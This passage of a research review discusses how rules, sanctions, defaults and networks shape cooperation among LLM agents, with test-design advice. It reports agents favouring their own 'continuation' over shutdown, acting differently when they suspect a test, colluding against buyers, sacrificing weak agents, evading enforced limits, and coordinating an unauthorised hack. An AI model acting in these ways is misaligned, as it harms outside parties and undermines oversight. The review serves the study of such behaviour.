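Without an added rule, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With any of the other three rules, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly finds that copying successful agents tends to lead large groups to poor outcomes, and concludes that such groups need institutions that support cooperation.

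In the public goods game, repetition achieved about a third of the possible gain when the six agents were present in equal shares, and 99% after selection. The rule was the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from changing the mix of models. But the same selection process achieved nothing without a rule that made cooperation profitable. Model choice mattered most once a suitable rule was in place, and the rule determined which models did well.

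The simulation only reshuffled six existing models. It didn't include agents built to exploit the others, or models whose behaviour changes as the population changes.

### When a stronger model can replace a rule

A smarter agent can't replace a contract in a one-shot dilemma, because working out the game more carefully only confirms that defecting gives a higher payoff. But some rules help a group collect and check information, and a strong model may be able to do that without them. Han tested where this happens.

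In one task, a group had to find the right answer among 12 candidates using 16 clue cards. Four workers each saw four cards, and none could solve the puzzle alone. Under the added rule, workers copied their clues into a shared table, and a program checked each entry against the card. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved every puzzle this way. It beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without the table by 58 percentage points, using the same number of model calls. The larger model reasoned better but didn't have all the clues in a usable form.

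Han compares each rule with a broken version of it, such as one that gives workers unreliable credentials, and credits the rule only with the extra gain from the working version. If the working version adds 30 points and the broken one adds 20, the rule gets credit for 10.

On three tasks in which the model could see the raw information, the gain credited to the rule was large for DeepSeek V3.2 and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was zero on all three tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Claude could do the rule's work itself. Each task had only ten paired trials, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but a designer would have good reason to retest such rules whenever a better model becomes available.

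Han also simulated agents who could send false reports for private gain. A 10% chance of an audit raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, about 13 points higher than when the agents got more accurate information but no audits. But when an audit couldn't establish whether a report was false, none of the four levels of sanction improved accuracy. This is almost true by construction, since a penalty can't depend on something nobody can observe. It is the extreme case of the earlier calculation, in which no fine deters free riding if half of all judgements are wrong.

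The reporters in that simulation were simple programs. When Han gave the task to Llama and Mistral models, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there was no dishonesty to deter. The result about sanctions is therefore about what any enforcement system needs, and it gives little evidence of how language models respond to threats.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives another reason why the same rule can help one model and not another. Its agents could help each other without losing anything, and the researchers automated parts of the exchange to find out why the agents didn't help. Some models failed to carry out the steps, and explicit protocols doubled their performance. Others understood the goal but withheld information, and a 10% share of the proceeds got them to cooperate. Neither remedy would do much for models with the other problem.

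### Is a new rule just a new prompt?

Every new rule adds text to the prompt, and rewording the defaults showed that text alone can change a model's choices. If the prompt is part of the agent, then none of these experiments compared the same agents under different rules.

People also learn the rules of an experiment from instructions, and a contract that nobody has read can't change anyone's decision. Changing a rule therefore requires some new text. Experiments need to test whether a model responds to the rule's consequences or to something else in the wording.

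Researchers can start by matching the wording as closely as possible. Chupilkin gave all agents the same general instructions but also told them the name of each market, which may have led a model to draw on descriptions of that market from economics textbooks. Tewolde and colleagues left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used one template for all three versions of their market and changed only the governance section, although that section contained much more guidance when penalties applied.

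A cleaner test would change only the size of a payment to cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. A payment of 2 points makes cooperating the best choice. With a payment of 0.5, defecting against a cooperator still earns 2.5 points, compared with 2 for cooperating. Because the prompts would otherwise be identical, a large difference in cooperation would be hard to blame on the wording.

*House Rules* comes close to testing this with a marketplace where agents in a poker tournament buy and sell code. All agents had the same cooperative prompt. When buyers no longer had to pay, purchases in three hours rose from 12.2 to 32.0, as one would expect from agents that respond to prices. Removing public reviews cut purchases from 12.2 to 2.5, but it also removed text that agents might have read as encouragement to buy. Neither figure measures cooperation in a dilemma, since buying more code isn't necessarily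 good for the group.

Comparing a rule with a broken version of it provides a stricter control. In one of Han's experiments, the agents' reports were identical in both conditions and included one false entry. A filter checked only the format of each entry in one condition, and also checked whether the evidence supported it in the other. Checking the evidence raised accuracy by 50 points, and the extra step of filtering can't explain this because both conditions had a filter.

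In a study that Tewolde describes, agents received a score for how similar they were to their partner, and they generally cooperated more when the score was higher. It made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or was arbitrary, so the agents were responding to the number itself rather than to any real similarity.

Neither control shows why a model cooperates. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate a model's motives from its incentives. Their agents had to earn credits to pay for their own computing, and an agent whose balance fell below zero would be shut down. In each round, the agent chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another model.

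The researchers told some agents that future partners would see their decisions. This should make an agent more generous if it cooperates only to be repaid later, but an agent that cares about its partner for the partner's own sake has no reason to change. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more when their choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, though it was already generous to nearly every partner and had little room to give more. The rule's effect therefore depended on the model, and the models' different motives are a plausible explanation.

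The experiment also provides some of the best evidence for the objection. Some prompts called the other model a "continuation" of the agent and others called it a "fork", but the descriptions were otherwise identical. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as the agent's concern for models that seem close to it. Still, changing one word changed the agent's choice, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same.

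Announcing that choices are public may also make a model more likely to treat the situation as a test. GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of sampled responses when its choices were private and in 27% when they were public. Some of its extra generosity could therefore come from trying to please an evaluator rather than trying to earn a good reputation, and comparing choices alone can't distinguish the two.

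## What do these findings mean for designing multi-agent AI systems?

Designers of multi-agent AI systems choose both the models and the rules the agents work under. Researchers disagree about which deserves more effort, but their disagreement is smaller than the titles of their papers suggest.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that safety research should test models inside their institutions. Agents share databases, code and computing power, which the paper calls "artificial commons", and a group can exhaust them even if each agent behaves well towards its own user. The paper proposes experiments to find out what makes a sanction interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, but doesn't call for more punishment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues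 likewise treat alignment as a question of whether the agents' surroundings make it worthwhile to comply.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) derives seven principles from research on human institutions. They cover reciprocal contributions, contestable authority, separate bodies for separate functions, independent judgement, correction of errors, human direction and regular revision of the rules. In a journal for AI researchers, for example, operators could earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. Törnberg admits this might produce superficial reviews, and treats all seven principles as hypotheses to test.

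### Why rules may not be enough

The argument for changing the agents as well as the rules is that rules can't enforce behaviour that can't be observed. Suppose two agents build software together under a contract that can enforce the delivery of code but not careful testing. Testing carefully takes 3 points from the agent that does it and gives each agent 2 points. The pair gains 1 point overall, but the agent that does the testing loses 1. Self-interested agents will therefore fulfil the contract with poorly tested code.

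*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of gap into a prisoner's dilemma by adding a hidden choice of effort. The table shows average scores for the pair's total welfare across five models, where 100 is best.

| Agents' instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| No added instruction | 9 | 89 | 87 |
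| Maximise the group's total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Selfish agents under enforced contracts cooperated 82% of the time, but they still saved effort on a hidden choice that the contract couldn't cover. Without that choice, they fell short of agents told to maximise the group's total by 16 points instead of 60.

The bottom row mostly shows that models follow instructions, because the score measures what the prompt told them to maximise. The middle row is more informative. Agents with no added instruction did about as well under an unenforced contract as under an enforced one, whereas selfish agents mostly needed enforcement. This fits the market experiment, where firms told to maximise profit largely ignored a written ban.

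Huang and colleagues also prove that no rule can close the gap completely. But the proof assumes that in some situations the best outcome isn't an equilibrium under any available rule, so designers can't learn from it how common those situations are.

Relying on aligned agents is harder to justify in open systems, which admit agents the designer knows nothing about. Tewolde points out that a platform can't assume every participant received the same moral instruction, or that participants will keep following it under pressure to earn more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a cooperative group to collapse. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *You Only Align Once*, they report that one aligned agent spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone, in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

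In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call for training itself to change. They argue that developers train agents as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, even though deploying the agents changes the world.

The two positions are compatible. Rules are the better protection against strangers, and the agents' own goals matter most where their actions can't be monitored. Three researchers, including Huang, worked on both the position paper and *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*.

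### Sanctions: who decides, on what evidence, and who can appeal

A program should impose sanctions when code can reliably detect violations. Language models that could punish often preferred rewards or punished contributors, and some agents given a manager's powers offered favours in exchange for support. Cases that require judgement are better left to a person or a separate body.

The program needs a record of what an agent did and who is responsible for it. Srinivasan (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls for a log entry at every handoff between agents and for identity standards that connect agents to their developers. Without that connection, a fine of 20 credits won't deter an operator who can discard the agent and register a new one for 5. Törnberg therefore assigns responsibility to the people or organisations that operate agents.

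Agents from different developers may also cause harm when they work together. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could divide liability in proportion to fault, make each developer liable for all of the harm, or presume that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is mainly responsible.

Appeals can make a sanction fairer and more effective. In the earlier example of mistaken punishment, a free rider gained 12 tokens and a quarter of judgements were wrong. The fine had to exceed 24 tokens to deter free riding, and each contributor lost about 6 tokens a round to mistakes. If appeals reverse 80% of mistaken fines and 10% of correct ones, a free rider still pays 67.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.9), but a contributor pays only 5% of the time (0.25 × 0.2). A fine just above 19.2 tokens is then enough, and contributors lose about 1 token a round.

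But an appeal has to bring in new information. If it reverses half of all fines regardless of guilt, the fine has to double to 48 tokens. Asking another copy of the model that made the first decision may add little, because copies share errors. Törnberg recommends recording every decision with its reasons and sending appeals to an independent reviewer. Reversal also has to be practical. A platform can hold a fine until the appeal deadline passes, but it can't restore an opportunity the agent missed.

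The rule's wording can also determine who is harmed. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three agents with unequal resources pay into a common fund. If the fund fell short, a rule could remove an agent, as a stand-in for penalties such as throttling or shutdown. Groups of GPT-5.1 agents lost a poorest agent in 81% of one-round games when they knew the poorest would be removed, compared with 22% when the prompt didn't identify who would be removed.

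Chen attributes the difference to naming the target, since the rule stayed the same. But agents who don't know the target can't work out that letting the fund fail is safe for them, so naming the target also changed the payoffs they could expect. Either way, concentrating losses on a known weak agent gives the others a reason to sacrifice it. Hiding the target protected it only briefly, because agents inferred the rule from the first removal. Over three rounds the rate was 65%, compared with 87% when the prompt named the target.

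### Defaults: what silence means

Agents crash, run out of time and return unreadable answers, so every system has a default for inaction, even if nobody chose it. If agents share computing time and the system repeats an agent's last request after a missed deadline, a crashed agent can hold 30 units indefinitely. If the system releases the units instead, the agent loses its place but others can work.

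If agents rarely miss a turn, the default applied when they do hardly changes average contributions. How much damage it does when it applies at the wrong moment matters more. For payments or deletions, the safest default is usually to do nothing.

Agents also shouldn't benefit from failing to respond. If a program fines only the choices agents submit, a free rider can avoid the fine by letting the deadline pass. The log should therefore record whether an agent chose an amount or the system filled it in.

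Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that auditing the model alone is not enough when a system pre-fills values, because the wording used to present those values has so much influence. Their permissive wording weakened both helpful and harmful defaults, so it makes sense when the system can't calculate a good value, although leaving the field blank may be even better. A designer who wants agents to adopt the value should test the exact sentence on each model and retest it after any edit.

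### Networks: messages, partners and exits

Twelve agents who can all message each other have 66 two-way channels. If each agent has only four partners, there are 24 channels, which are easier to log and check, but useful discoveries spread more slowly. If cooperative behaviour can spread through conversation, as Hsing and colleagues report, harmful plans may spread the same way, so the operator needs to be able to close a channel.

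Messages can also make agents' judgements less independent. Törnberg suggests recording each reviewer's assessment before that reviewer sees the others', and choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families.

No experiment has established a best number of partners for language-model agents in general. The rule b/c > k applies to agents who copy successful neighbours, and fixed networks had inconsistent effects on language models. Better reasons to limit the number of partners are the extra messages each one adds and the damage one faulty agent can do. Giving agents similar numbers of partners also avoids hubs, whose failure would affect many others.

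Among people, cooperation was high when either partner could end a link but both had to agree to a new one. This rule is a sensible starting point for AI agents, provided that a dropped agent can't return under another name. Some agents do work that others depend on, so the system needs a replacement for such an agent before anyone may drop it. The operator should also be able to end any link, because two agents that collude have no reason to separate.

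### A test plan with 54 cells

Chen's method changes one rule at a time. Törnberg adds that rules can strengthen or undermine each other, which only tests of combinations can reveal. Suppose a company wants to test the following options:

| Choice | Versions |
|---|---|
| Model | A, B or C |
| Sanction | none, agents fine each other, or a program fines low contributors |
| Contribution after a missed turn | 0 or 10 units |
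| Network | 11 partners each, 4 fixed partners, or 4 partners that agents may replace |

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations, or cells. In each cell, 12 copies of one model play 15 rounds. Each agent has 20 units of computing time per round, and each unit it spends on testing shared code saves its partners 1.6 units in total, split equally among them. Agents end a round with 32 units each if they all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. Agents can't send messages, so links affect only who benefits from whose testing. The software skips 10% of turns at random, because otherwise the default might never apply.

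With 20 groups per cell, the plan needs 1,080 groups and 194,400 turns. If average contributions vary between groups in the same cell with a standard deviation of 4 units, the difference between two cells is uncertain by about 2.5 units either way. To compare two sanctions for one model, the company can average over the six combinations of default and network, which reduces the uncertainty to about 1 unit.

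Each cell needs several measurements:

| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Average contribution | Whether the agents cooperate |
| Earnings after fines | Whether the sanctions cost more than they achieve |
| Fines on high and low contributors | Whether the sanctions hit the right agents |
| Contributions chosen and filled in automatically | Whether a default changes decisions or only covers absences |
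| Lowest earnings in each group | Whether one agent pays for the others' success |
| Attempts to break a rule | Whether agents would defect without enforcement |
| Gains and losses outside the group | Whether cooperation harms anyone else |

Attempts to break a rule matter because enforcement can hide them. In a fishing game run by Huang and colleagues, selfish agents tried to exceed the agreed catch in 28.2% of rounds even when a program enforced the limit.

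### Which controls to add

A control version can keep the same notices but set every deduction to zero, to separate the effect of a fine from that of the text announcing it. Han made a similar comparison between working rules and broken ones. If the interface displays the default value, a version that doesn't display it provides the baseline for measuring the default's net pull. Each rule should also appear in several wordings, spread evenly across the 20 groups, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

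Adding zero-fine versions of both sanctions and a third, no-default condition in every combination would increase the plan from 54 cells to 135. Testing the two zero-fine versions with one default and one network would add only six cells.

Some controls help explain why agents behave as they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a model with a scripted partner and tells the model the partner's rule. This removes the need to guess what the partner will do, so selfishness is easier to distinguish from mistakes. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) includes a control with enough resources for everyone. If agents still take too little or behave erratically in that control, a conflict of interest can't be the cause.

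### Finding a rule that works for one model only

An average over models can hide opposite effects. Chen tested five rules on seven models in 228 combinations of resources and targets. The table shows the average share of agents lost for two of the rules and two of the models.

| Model | Everyone goes if the fund is short at the end | The richest goes after each failed round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 9% |
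| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 58% |

Switching to the second rule reduces losses by 32 percentage points for Gemini and increases them by 58 for Claude. The two effects average to an increase of 13 points, which is far from the result for either model. A company that chose this rule based on tests with Gemini and later switched to Claude would be using the worst of the five rules for its new model.

In the 54-cell plan, the company should therefore calculate each sanction's effect separately for each model, then test whether those effects differ, because an effect can be statistically significant for one model and not for another even when the two estimates are almost equal. The plan also has 36 comparisons between a sanction and no sanction within the same model, default and network. If no sanction had any effect, about two would still look significant at the usual 5% level, so the company should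 repeat any surprising result with new groups before relying on it.

A rule that works fairly well with all three models may be a better choice than one that is excellent with two and disastrous with the third. The plan still wouldn't show how the models behave when they interact with each other. Adding mixed groups, with four copies of each model, would test this and bring the plan to 72 cells.

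### When more cooperation does harm

Agents can cooperate at somebody else's expense. In the simulated market described earlier, two firms that divide the products between them together gain about 711 per round, but higher prices and lower output cost buyers about 889. A test that measured only the firms' earnings would count this as successful cooperation.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion by its harm to other agents or outside parties, whether or not the participants benefit. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studies whether agents accept secret tools when told the tools are unfair to others. It includes fair tools as a control, since an agent that accepts every tool may just tend to use tools.

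Manipulation can raise cooperation too. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), a language model proposed ways to persuade 80 simulated agents to cooperate. Without restrictions, the system chose campaigns aimed at the network's hubs all ten times, and cooperation reached 87.3%. Cooperation reached 77.0% under a ban on fear and misleading claims and limits on the campaigns' strength. The autonomy score was 0.985 with these restrictions and 0.867 without them, and fairness was also higher with them.

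This trade-off is partly an assumption, because one formula made the simulated agents more likely to cooperate when exposed to persuasion, and another subtracted the same exposure from their autonomy. The experiment shows that a designer who selects for cooperation alone will select manipulative methods if they work, but not how much autonomy real agents or people would lose.

Agents may also coordinate for purposes nobody authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a real case in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Törnberg recommends measuring what a group can accomplish separately from whether it stays within its authorised goals, because better coordination can make a group more capable but less likely to stay within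 those goals.

### Mechanism cards

AI companies often publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, test results and limitations. Tewolde proposes similar mechanism cards for rules that support cooperation. A card would state what the rule requires from a platform, what theory guarantees, which version researchers tested, how well it worked and what went wrong. The automatic fines in the simulated market could have a card like this:

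| Part of the card | Automatic fines for dividing a market |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The platform sees all quantities and can fine or suspend firms |
| Theory | Fines deter collusion if the expected penalty exceeds the gain |
| Version tested | Two firms, two products, three models |
| Results | Strong or severe collusion in 24% of runs, compared with 71% without the rules |
| Problems | Some firms continued after fines; firms might satisfy the measure without competing |

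With a card like this, a designer could see that a rule has never been tested with the models or group sizes in a planned system. The card would also need a date, because Chen recommends repeating the tests after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rule. An expiry date would force a review, which is needed because agents can't be relied on to update bad rules themselves. Huang and colleagues' agents renegotiated enforced contracts in only 12.2% of the rounds in which those contracts were inefficient.

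### Evidence from systems in use

There is little evidence on how these rules perform outside experiments. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents with machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions. It implements several of his principles, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no comparison with other rules.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses an existing catalogue of failures from 1,642 records of multi-agent systems performing tasks. It reports that almost all the failures fit problems that human organizations also have to solve. This supports borrowing ideas from research on organizations, but classifying past failures can't show whether a different sanction, default or network would have prevented them. An operator with many similar teams of agents could test this by randomly assigning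 different sanctions, defaults or networks to the teams.
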